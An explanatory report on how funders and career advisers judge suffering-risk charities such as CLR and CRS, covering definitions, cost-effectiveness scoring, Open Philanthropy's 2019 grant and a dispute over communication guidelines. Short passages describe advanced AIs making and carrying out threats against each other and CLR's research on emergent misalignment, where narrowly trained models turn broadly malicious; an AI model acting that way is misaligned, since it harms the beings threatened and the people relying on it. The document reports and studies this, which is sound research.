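# How outside funders and career advisers assess work on suffering risks

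## What suffering-risk work is and how outsiders judge it

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering vastly greater than all the suffering that has existed on Earth. The idea developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. A handful of small charities study s-risks and look for ways to reduce them. They depend partly on money, recruits and goodwill from people who care mainly about other problems, and those people have to decide whether the work deserves support.

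### Two meanings of the term

Max Daniel, a researcher in the field, gave a widely used definition of s-risks in his talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017). He defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering Earth has seen. Daniel treated s-risks as a kind of existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. S-risks stand out because they combine the widest scope (how many beings suffer) with the greatest severity (how badly each one suffers). Daniel compared them with factory farming, which he considered roughly as severe but much smaller in scope.

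In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni follows the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann in sorting the possible causes into three classes. Incidental s-risks are side effects. For example, a future economy might run on software that can feel and that suffers as it works. Slavery is a historical parallel, since slaveholders caused suffering they did not want for its own sake. Agential s-risks involve an agent that inflicts suffering on purpose, such as a sadistic dictator or an AI system carrying out a threat. Natural s-risks arise without any agent; for example, wild animals may be suffering on other planets now.

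In a narrower sense, also in use, an s-risk is a risk of a future so bad that human extinction would have been better. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, has an entry for roughly this idea under the name *Hellish existential catastrophe*, but people often just say "s-risk". In a thread there, *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, someone who had done research on reducing s-risks admitted they still had no perfectly clear definition. They generally meant suffering on an astronomical scale that is also enough to make the value of the future negative.

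An example adapted from Daniel's talk shows how large the gap between the two senses is. In it, all the suffering in Earth's history counts as one unit, and our descendants settle space and build a civilisation that contains a million units of suffering and three million units of happiness. In the broad sense, an s-risk has occurred, with a million times the suffering in Earth's history. But if a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering, this future is two million units better than extinction, which would leave neither. To use invented figures, an evaluator could put the broad outcome at 40%, because they think a huge future population is quite likely and any huge population will include many miserable lives. The same evaluator could, without contradiction, put the narrow outcome at 0.1%, because they think hardly anyone would choose or tolerate a future in which misery predominates.

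In *S-risks*, a 2022 profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton calls it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen. He guesses that the chance of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low", and much lower than the chance of extinction itself. The first claim is weaker than it may look, because Hilton calls some suffering very likely but vast amounts only possible.

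The line between the two senses also depends on one's ethics. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the same future is worth minus seven million units and is worse than extinction after all.

### Longtermism and suffering-focused ethics

Most s-risk work starts from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* begins its argument with the example that if a child will cut a foot on broken glass in a forest, it hardly matters whether that happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and at one generation per century, 100 million years holds a million generations. Existing institutions neglect these generations because they can't vote or buy anything today. The argument also claims that people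 alive now can do something to help them. DiGiovanni separates this practical claim from the moral one, and someone could accept the moral claim but doubt the practical one, especially for events as remote as s-risks.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering special weight over creating happiness. On the milder views, suffering counts for more, so an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Other views, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, give suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness can justify a net increase in the worst kinds of suffering. DiGiovanni also describes a related position called the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating one with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. Someone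 who holds this position need not put relieving suffering ahead of making existing people happier, but will still worry a lot about futures full of miserable lives.

People can care about s-risks without holding any of these views, since practically every moral theory counts suffering as bad when all else is equal. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery that has some terrible outcomes among the prizes. In this analogy, reducing s-risks makes the tickets one already holds worth more, which is good whether or not one wants to buy others. According to Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's book on s-risks, Baumann argues that even total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, have reason to care. Preventing severe suffering is also a fairly safe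 choice for someone unsure which moral theory is right, because people who disagree about what makes a future good mostly agree that severe suffering makes it bad.

These arguments give a reason to care about s-risks, but they don't show that s-risks should come first. DiGiovanni grants that under classical utilitarianism, securing a very happy future can take priority if s-risks are improbable enough. The scale of the possible suffering is much of the case for prioritizing s-risks for someone with a suffering-focused view, while everyone else's ranking depends on how probable s-risks are and how easily anyone can reduce them.

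### The organisations and what they do

Two organisations do most of the work that carries the s-risk label. The older is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in London. It started in July 2013 as a volunteer project called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. FRI belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that had also run projects in global health, animal welfare and community building before it narrowed its focus to s-risks. In March 2020 EAF renamed FRI as CLR and kept its own name only for its legal entities. Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) explains that the staff found the FRI brand "confusing and grandiose" for a group of their size. CLR moved its operations to an independent British charity at the end of 2021,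 and EAF ceased operations in 2025. A grant to EAF in 2019, a criticism of FRI and a donation to CLR today therefore all concern more or less the same project.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a separate, smaller organization. Baumann and the philosopher Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020 (EA Forum, 2020). Brian Tomasik, whose essays on far-future suffering did much to start the field, is an adviser.

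CLR's main subject is conflict between powerful AI systems. Wars between people cause suffering that neither side wanted for its own sake, and CLR's researchers worry that advanced AIs could likewise make terrible threats against one another and carry them out. One of their proposals is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how AIs bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise be. For example, designers might give an AI a surrogate goal by making it care about some harmless thing as much as about its real aims. An extortionist would then target the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if the bargaining failed.

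Research on malevolent actors starts from the psychological finding that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. This suggests that people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually inclined to seek power and good at getting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now studies a similar pattern in language models, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes becomes broadly malicious. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists the group's part in the original paper on the subject and its work on a training technique that helps prevent the effect.

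Digital minds are the third big topic. If software can suffer, people might create enormous numbers of suffering programs without realizing it, particularly if the programs have no way to complain. CRS works on this too, and on the possible spread of factory farming or wild animals into space. But it spends more of its effort than CLR does on moral philosophy and political institutions.

Both groups also put a lot of work into getting more people involved, through fellowships, career advice and, at CLR, grants. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing s-risks. CLR set out to raise $400,000 for 2026, and Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000, half of it for keeping key staff.

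### The outside evaluators

Here, an outside evaluator is a funder, adviser, donor or critic whose main aim is not s-risk reduction. The largest is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has to judge whether an organisation would use a grant better than the alternatives would. It can limit its exposure by funding for a fixed term, as when it gave the Effective Altruism Foundation $1 million over two years in 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with the long-term future, had given CLR more than $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

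Readers of 80,000 Hours may spend years acting on a career recommendation, but only if they can find jobs in the field. A shortage of openings therefore counts against a field, however important the problem is. 80,000 Hours rates s-risks as "sometimes recommended".

Individual donors choose between charities, usually without staff to investigate them. CLR is especially hard for them to judge because it does not publish much of its research on when and how to intervene. CRS depends on individual donors for all of its money. Finally, critics, mostly on the EA Forum, publish objections to the ideas or to how the organisations behave. They commit no money, but funders and donors read their objections.

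### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Most of these evaluators share a way of comparing problems. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, and the EA Forum history of the framework credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with the mathematical version of late 2014, which 80,000 Hours adopted. It asks how much good an extra person or dollar would do, and splits the answer into three ratios:

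$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person or \$}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person or \$}}$$

The first ratio is scale, the second is tractability (80,000 Hours calls it solvability) and the third is neglectedness. The third ratio is large when few people work on a problem, because one more person is then a big proportional increase. The intermediate units cancel, so the equation is true by definition and the only difficulty is estimating the terms.

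Because the three terms are multiplied, one very small term can make the product small even when the other two are large. For example, problem A could be a hundred times bigger than problem B and get a hundredth of the money, yet still score lower because hardly anything people try on it works.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of it | 10,000 units | 100 units |
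| Current spending per year | $1 million | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 100% | 1% |
| Share solved per 1% increase | 0.000001% | 0.1% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1 unit | 10 units |

A's score is 10,000 × 0.000001 × 100, or 1. With B's tractability, it would be 100,000. So the money should go to B, even though A scores much higher on the other two factors.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses ageing as an example. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a tiny number of institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours treats this difficulty as a major, though possibly not decisive, reason against working on it now.

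S-risk researchers accept this logic. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel rejected the argument that s-risks should come first because they are the worst risks, and said there would be no sense in trying to reduce them if that were completely intractable. The researchers and outsiders therefore disagree mostly about the estimates, and most of all about whether anyone can predictably reduce s-risks.

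Counting the people who work on s-risks also doesn't fully measure how neglected they are, because people who work on AI safety for other reasons may reduce some s-risks too. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

To avoid multiplying huge and tiny numbers, 80,000 Hours scores a problem's scale, neglectedness and tractability in points, with two points for every tenfold increase, and adds them up. A problem gets the lowest tractability score, zero, if doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of it. A problem with that score, the top score for scale (16) and the neglectedness score for $1 million of annual spending (10) totals 26. On 80,000 Hours' own very rough conversion, this means that each extra person working on it saves the equivalent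 of 100,000 years of healthy life per year. An evaluator who thinks that nobody yet knows how to reduce s-risks at all would have to score tractability below zero, the lowest score in the table, or s-risks would still rank near the top because of their scale and neglectedness.

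## Open Philanthropy: one grant and a mixed verdict

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended giving the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1 million over two years for general operations and some of its research. EAF was then the parent of the group that is now CLR. Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. They and EAF's staff reviewed the two-paragraph public explanation of the grant before publication, but Beckstead and Zabel didn't write it. That explanation is the main public record of Open Philanthropy's view of s-risk work.

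The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, but it can decline them. It filed this one under "Effective Altruism", and Open Philanthropy likewise described the grant as part of its work to grow and support that community. Open Philanthropy later listed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Both categories cover support for a movement and its people. Presumably, then, the funders only had to decide that EAF was a part of the movement worth supporting, not that s-risks deserve money more than pandemics do.

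EAF's grant was fairly ordinary in size. Karnofsky counted 311 grants and over $200 million in recommendations for 2019 in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, so the average grant was around $650,000 and EAF's was about half a percent of the total. That year, Open Philanthropy gave $4.8 million to 80,000 Hours and nearly $2.8 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's infrastructure. Karnofsky mentioned both among the year's major grants to effective altruism but left out EAF's.

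### How ambivalence led to a grant

Open Philanthropy began its reasoning by describing EAF as an organisation with a particular emphasis on reducing the risks of future suffering, and saying that it valued preventing suffering too. It therefore cared about the problem, though it may have disagreed with EAF about how much weight suffering should get.

But Open Philanthropy also believed that the work could be "counterproductive" if people didn't communicate about it carefully, because it is both speculative and suffering-focused. Open Philanthropy didn't specify the harm. It may have feared that readers would conclude the future isn't worth protecting, that outsiders would see all longtermists as cranks, or something else.

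Whatever the harm was, this is a worry about sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an action makes things better or worse. It differs from the complaint that s-risks are intractable. Funding work on an intractable problem only wastes money, but funding counterproductive work also makes things worse. However, EAF could address this worry by writing differently or choosing other projects, whereas it could hardly make an intractable problem tractable.

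Because of this worry, Open Philanthropy was "ambivalent" about EAF's work up to then, although it felt unambiguously positive about some projects, which it didn't name. EAF's earlier projects covered much more than s-risks, so the praise may not have been for s-risk research at all.

A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF to approach longtermism with more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share, which Open Philanthropy also wanted from its other grantees in the same area. For example, someone with suffering-focused ethics and someone who cares just as much about happiness can both want to stop powerful AI systems from carrying out threats against each other, though they may well disagree about whether it is good for humanity to settle the galaxy.

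Some invented numbers help explain why an ambivalent funder would pay for this. Suppose EAF can spend a year either researching how to prevent such threats or writing essays arguing that the future will probably be terrible.

| Project | Value to a suffering-focused donor | Value to a funder with other values |
|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing threats | 6 | 4 |
| Essays on how bad the future will be | 8 | −10 |

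Without a grant, EAF writes the essays. A grant that persuades it to do the research instead is worth 14 units to the funder: 4 from the research and 10 from avoiding the damage the essays would do. The suffering-focused donor loses only 2 units. Open Philanthropy published no calculation like this, but the same reasoning would explain why it gave a million dollars despite its mixed feelings. It also makes the grant rather weak evidence that Open Philanthropy thought highly of s-risk research in itself, since it was partly buying influence over the direction of the field.

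Around this time, EAF also tried to address the communication problem more directly by drawing up guidelines on how to write about s-risks. The relationship with Open Philanthropy continued after the grant ended. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* records that CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff.

Open Philanthropy gave no estimate of how likely or tractable s-risks are, and no evidence that EAF's earlier work had reduced any risk. These omissions would be more damning if it had routinely published such estimates and evidence for its other grants. In the same annual review, Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy had not yet developed a robust, repeatable way of checking whether its money had made a difference. Its staff had finished one major internal case study and saw only "hints of impact" in criminal justice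 reform and farm animal welfare, the two areas where its giving was most mature and aimed at near-term results. The team that examined the debatable assumptions behind its choice of causes was fully occupied with whether transformative AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and nobody on it was estimating the probability of s-risks.

### Later grants

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy has given CLR any more money. CLR lists "Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)" among its institutional donors, but without an amount or a date. This could refer to the 2019 grant, since CLR was part of EAF until the end of 2021. There is no clear public sign that Open Philanthropy renewed that grant when the two years were up, and no published reason for stopping. CLR may not have asked for more, or it may have received money that neither side itemises in public.

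CRS relies entirely on individual donors, so it presumably has no current grant from Coefficient. Grants to individual researchers are harder to rule out, because Coefficient also pays for fellowships and career transitions, and someone interested in s-risks could receive this funding without the term appearing in the grant description.

Open Philanthropy made other grants to EAF that are easy to mistake for support for s-risk work. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reproduces the funder's notes on them. According to its entry *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research*, EAF received $15,358 in April 2020 to look into possible European policies on development aid. The site's January 2022 entry lists a much larger grant for the same subject and mentions further support in October 2020. Its April 2022 entry lists a grant for biosecurity.

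| Date | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1,000,000 | General operations and some of EAF's research |
| April 2020 | $15,358 | Research on development aid policy |
| January 2022 | $697,268 | Research and advocacy on development aid policy |
| April 2022 | $200,000 | Research and advocacy on biosecurity policy |

The grants to EAF in this table add up to over $1.9 million, nearly double the true figure for s-risks. CLR had already left EAF by the time of the two 2022 grants. Even the true figure is an upper limit, because general operations covered more than s-risk research.

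Open Philanthropy also funded research on whether AI systems could be conscious, a question that matters a lot to s-risk researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists a $210,552 grant for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally for its own sake). Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, got $237,931 for the same project, according to Longterm Wiki's entry for Mila. The money was for students, postdoctoral researchers, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy classed both grants under potential risks from advanced AI and gave no s-risk rationale for them. Still, a reliable way to tell which software can suffer would help anyone trying to prevent that suffering.

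### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said it had expanded quickly and stretched itself too thin, because each new cause took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more "bought in" on. It said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision didn't reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities for impact, and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

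Good Ventures published no list of the areas it was leaving, but when Open Philanthropy told the EA Forum about the decision, it mentioned digital minds as a slightly different case. Its staff had been interested in exploring research on the moral patienthood of digital minds as a potential new area, and Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The decision is therefore better described as declining to enter the field than as shutting down an established programme. In the forum discussion, *An update from Good Ventures*, one commenter nevertheless counted digital minds among the areas losing money, along with wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and gene editing. Neither funder mentioned s-risks.

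The effect on digital minds research is hard to measure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied heavily on this money for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* believed that the group had also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

In the discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna either didn't think the abandoned areas were valuable or found them too weird to be associated with. Moskovitz replied that he believed they were all valuable, at least in expectation, but that they had downsides for the whole movement. He said, for example, that digital minds research encourages people to think that AI safety is about machines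 becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

He later took back at least part of that reply, saying that readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. He didn't mean to argue against research on digital minds, which he placed "within the circle of moral concern", and he hoped that another funder would take it up. Besides reputation, he was concerned about energy, attention, stress and political influence, all of which he considered scarcer than money. He thought that supporting something he wasn't convinced by used up more of them.

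A rule like this is particularly hard on small fields. Suppose any unusual cause takes 50 hours of a donor's attention a year, whatever its size. A field that can absorb $50 million then takes one hour per million dollars, while a field that can absorb $500,000, the amount EAF received per year, takes 100 hours per million. The donor could pass over the small field even if it did more good per dollar. Moskovitz said much the same of insect welfare, which was "not a lot of $s in itself" but one of a growing number of small areas that each needed defending.

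Habryka objected that Moskovitz could give money to things he thought were good without defending each of them, as other billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves. He also doubted that research on digital minds would damage anyone's reputation, and argued that a willingness to pursue strange questions had attracted some of the movement's other big donors, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Another commenter noted that nearly all the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. A third disagreed with Habryka about digital minds, saying that even well-educated friends found it bizarre to spend money on the welfare of future machines, and that a hostile journalist could easily write that story. These comments are weak evidence about public opinion, but Moskovitz's argument from attention would hold even if nobody outside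 the movement noticed the grants.

Moskovitz confirmed that he had cut whole areas of funding. He had first tried to be more selective, but his impressions when he approved a grant didn't predict well enough which grants he would regret, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. Excluding whole areas solved this problem, but it also meant rejecting some good projects unread. Applicants in a field like digital minds could no longer get funding just by persuading Open Philanthropy's staff.

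On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider some research on macrostrategy (roughly, which large-scale developments matter most for the long-term future), case by case. Berger didn't regard this as a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors and could take projects to them if Good Ventures wasn't interested. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a January 2026 review of the field, listed the new policy among its funding opportunities, with the cautious wording that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work.

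### Coefficient Giving in 2026

By then Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. When it announced the new name, it complained that most donors pick causes from personal passion or experience and so miss chances to do more good. The events of 2024 suggest that Moskovitz, its largest donor, also does this to some extent, although he would probably say that he was being honest about his limits.

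Far more money is available than in 2019. Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of it. Grants for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. CLR's $400,000 fundraising target for 2026 is less than Coefficient gave to technical AI safety on an average day in 2025. Members of Coefficient's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026.

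If Coefficient doesn't fund s-risk work, a lack of money is probably not the reason. Limited staff time is more plausible. Berger wrote that helping to start new organisations takes much more staff time per dollar at first than expanding grants to existing ones, and that both rely on the same grantmakers. Several people who did big-picture thinking about AI at Coefficient left in 2025. Berger was glad that outside groups such as Forethought could do this work, but he also wanted more researchers at Coefficient who could turn it into funding plans. Zabel, one of the two people who investigated the EAF grant, now leads preparations for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon.

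Berger also warned against becoming too cautious as the organisation grows, and wanted it to keep making occasional bets on neglected topics that seem weird. In 2019, the year of the EAF grant, Open Philanthropy made one of the bets he was proudest of, giving $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme in AI safety. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient has published no comparable account of the results of the EAF grant, which was four times as large.

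Coefficient Giving now has 14 funds and still chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The funds cover subjects including economic growth and biosecurity. In May, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced one for strep A vaccines, with just over $140 million already raised. None of the 14 is specifically for s-risks or digital minds.

The nearest fit is probably Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, which supports work on global catastrophes that its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds don't cover. It has given more than $400 million, and it supports academic research, fellowships, career changes and community building, which are most of the things CLR and CRS do. But the fund defines a global catastrophic risk as one that threatens severe and perhaps permanent harm to humans around the world, and many of the victims in s-risk scenarios are animals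 or software. Read literally, the definition excludes a future in which people live well and run trillions of suffering programs, which would be among the worst outcomes s-risk researchers can imagine.

The AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, may suit some projects better. Longterm Wiki lists the two Montreal grants on AI consciousness under that fund, and CLR's research on emergent misalignment would interest people who have never heard of s-risks. An application for this kind of work would rest on an aim that different value systems share, as Open Philanthropy wanted in 2019, and the reviewers wouldn't need an opinion about s-risks.

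## The communication guidelines and the dispute over them

Open Philanthropy did not specify what harm it thought careless writing about s-risks might do, but two sets of communication guidelines from 2019 give a fairly clear idea. Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant to EAF, wrote one set and worked with EAF on both.

### How writing about s-risks might backfire

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that someone with three traits might conclude that human extinction would be an improvement, and try to cause it or sabotage efforts to prevent it. The first trait is pessimism, the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good. The second is unilateralism, the belief that one should maximise expected value as one sees it, whatever common sense or other people advise. The third is taking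 ideas seriously, which leads a person to look for creative and unconventional ways to act on their beliefs.

EAF's staff said they already discouraged unilateralism. They didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which they considered a core part of effective altruism. That left pessimism, which people might pick up from EAF's own essays.

As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 people read about s-risks and 10% of them become pessimists. If 1% of readers are unilateralists, 10% take ideas seriously enough to act on them, and these traits are independent, then ten readers have all three. Halving the number of pessimists reduces that to five. Halving the number of unilateralists would have the same effect without requiring anyone to keep quiet about a moral view.

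EAF also argued that violence would be bad for people who only want to reduce suffering. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, which could easily increase suffering. AI alignment researchers would stop trusting anyone they associated with the attempt, and donors and recruits would stay away. EAF thought that if suffering-focused altruists became "a despised group", they couldn't do any useful work.

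The evidence for this danger is thin. EAF said it knew of no specific case of such aggression, and it cited no research on how readers react to pessimistic writing. But the lack of cases isn't very reassuring, because the harm EAF feared is rare and extreme, and few people had heard of s-risks in 2019. A precaution with small downsides could be worth taking. Much of the later dispute was about whether the downsides of this one were small, and who bore them.

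### The two documents

EAF wrote its guidelines first, in March 2019, for effective altruists who focus on reducing suffering in the long-term future. The September 2019 version covers all public communication, including personal blogs, social media, talks and scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how bad the future could be overall. They advised writers to picture their least sophisticated reader before publishing, and to consider how people might garble the idea in retelling it. They also advised writers to reconsider publishing any text whose core message was that destroying the world might be good, and suggested the option of circulating sensitive material privately, as EAF had done successfully.

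EAF asked writers who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions to "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, adding that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The suggested reading included Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. EAF also discouraged graphic descriptions of suffering unless they were essential to the point. It didn't ask anyone to lie, and wanted honesty to take priority if it conflicted with cooperation.

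Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for the other side, mainly organisations that wrote about preventing extinction. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a tragic future, for instance because of conflict between AI systems, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about extinction. He also asked them to point out when an argument assumes that creating many happy generations is very valuable, or that future lives will be good on average.

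80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and two other organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did several prominent longtermists, including Bostrom and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

Beckstead asked writers to highlight, where appropriate, ideas for preventing astronomical harms, and he put this request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. It applied only if the writer was comfortable doing so and thought it plausibly helpful, the audience was open to unusual ideas, and the text followed EAF's guidelines.

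| | Beckstead's guidelines | EAF's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Organisations working on extinction and other existential risks | People focused on reducing future suffering |
| What to mention more | Flawed futures, s-risks, contested assumptions | Practical solutions, moral uncertainty, opposing arguments |
| What to avoid | Implying that survival guarantees a good future | Promoting pessimism about the future, needless graphic detail |
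| If cooperation conflicts with truth or honesty | Side with the truth | Side with honesty |

Both documents also condemned violence in the name of doing good and asked readers to report anyone who advocated it. In Beckstead's examples, robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause would break this rule, but lying to donors would not, because the rule covered only violence.

EAF's advice required some writers to give up more than others, depending on their moral views. According to Vollmer and colleagues, most researchers who focused on reducing suffering expected the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. The best case for working on s-risks then rested on strong moral assumptions or on neglectedness. Such a researcher could leave out pessimism about the future and lose little. But a philosopher who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering will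 expect almost any huge future to be bad on balance, and omitting that conclusion might mean omitting the main point of their work.

### Knutsson's criticism

Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, objected strongly to EAF's advice. He had been an early employee of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a researcher at FRI. His paper *The World Destruction Argument* discusses the familiar objection that negative utilitarianism would recommend destroying the world. Knutsson argued that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would recommend killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. EAF's guidelines linked to this paper in the section on how to avoid making readers think about extinction.

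Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, sent Knutsson both sets of guidelines on July 18, 2019. Neither was public, and both came with a request to get permission before sharing them. Knutsson criticised them to EAF, then left FRI. In October he published an essay about them (Knutsson, 2019), which quoted Torges as saying that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, Torges expected more widely read texts to take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important 80,000 Hours content and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

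The effect on academic work is the best-documented part of Knutsson's complaint. On July 26, Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges didn't press him. The same day, Torges asked if he could tell "Nick", presumably Beckstead, that Knutsson wasn't comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic. Torges compared this to the reservations of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford. EAF had named GPI among the organisations that Beckstead's guidelines were for, but GPI isn't on the list of endorsers.

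Other incidents are less clear. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other director, told Knutsson he had spoken with someone who was about to publish an EA Forum post quoting the paper. By Knutsson's account, Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who had given a seminar on whether extinction could be good overall. Knutsson didn't know what Torges had said, and accepted that a warning about extremists would have been fine. Knutsson also wrote that someone had essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines, but he didn't quote or name this person.

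None of this stopped anyone from publishing, and people often suggest changes to each other's papers, as Knutsson himself said. But he thought Torges's suggestion was different because EAF had just made an agreement with someone who investigated its million-dollar grant. EAF was also one of very few funders in the field, so a young researcher could reasonably worry about turning down even a friendly request.

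Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole reason for the guidelines. He argued that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had all promoted moral views that could seem to justify killing for the sake of a better future, and that it therefore wasn't credible that they were so worried about ethical theories leading to murder. He suspected that Beckstead wanted his own values to spread and competing ones to fade.

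This is a guess about motives, and Beckstead's text is some evidence against it. He warned his own side that discussing cosmic stakes in consequentialist terms could encourage extremism, and suggested readings on moral uncertainty and good behaviour to counter that risk. But he didn't ask anyone to stop arguing that the future could be astronomically valuable, although a fanatic could misuse that belief too. A possible defence of treating the two views differently is that nobody can replace humanity with happier beings today, whereas a pessimist could start sabotaging efforts to prevent a pandemic.

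Knutsson admitted that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay, and said he didn't mean to accuse anyone at EAF of malice. He thought Torges was a nice person who believed he was helping those who suffer.

Many readers were unimpressed by Knutsson's essay. In the EA Forum discussion *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one commenter called the essay "a trumped up and petty drama piece" and thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. The commenter also faulted Knutsson for hardly checking his claims and giving the people he accused no chance to reply. Another objected to publishing confidential correspondence. A third asked people to comment instead of just downvoting, since the essay was about silencing dissent.

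Knutsson probably hurt his case by mixing the guidelines with complaints about reading lists, ghostwriting and a line on Bostrom's CV. He had to correct and apologise for part of the ghostwriting claim. One commenter thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable. The complaint about the right of reply was fair when the essay appeared, but Knutsson afterwards put his questions about the guidelines to both organisations.

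### Was the grant conditional on the guidelines?

Knutsson's most serious suggestion was that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF hadn't written its guidelines. He gathered this from a conversation with an EAF manager but didn't report the manager's words, so readers can't tell whether the manager knew of a condition on the grant or was only speculating about what had persuaded the funder.

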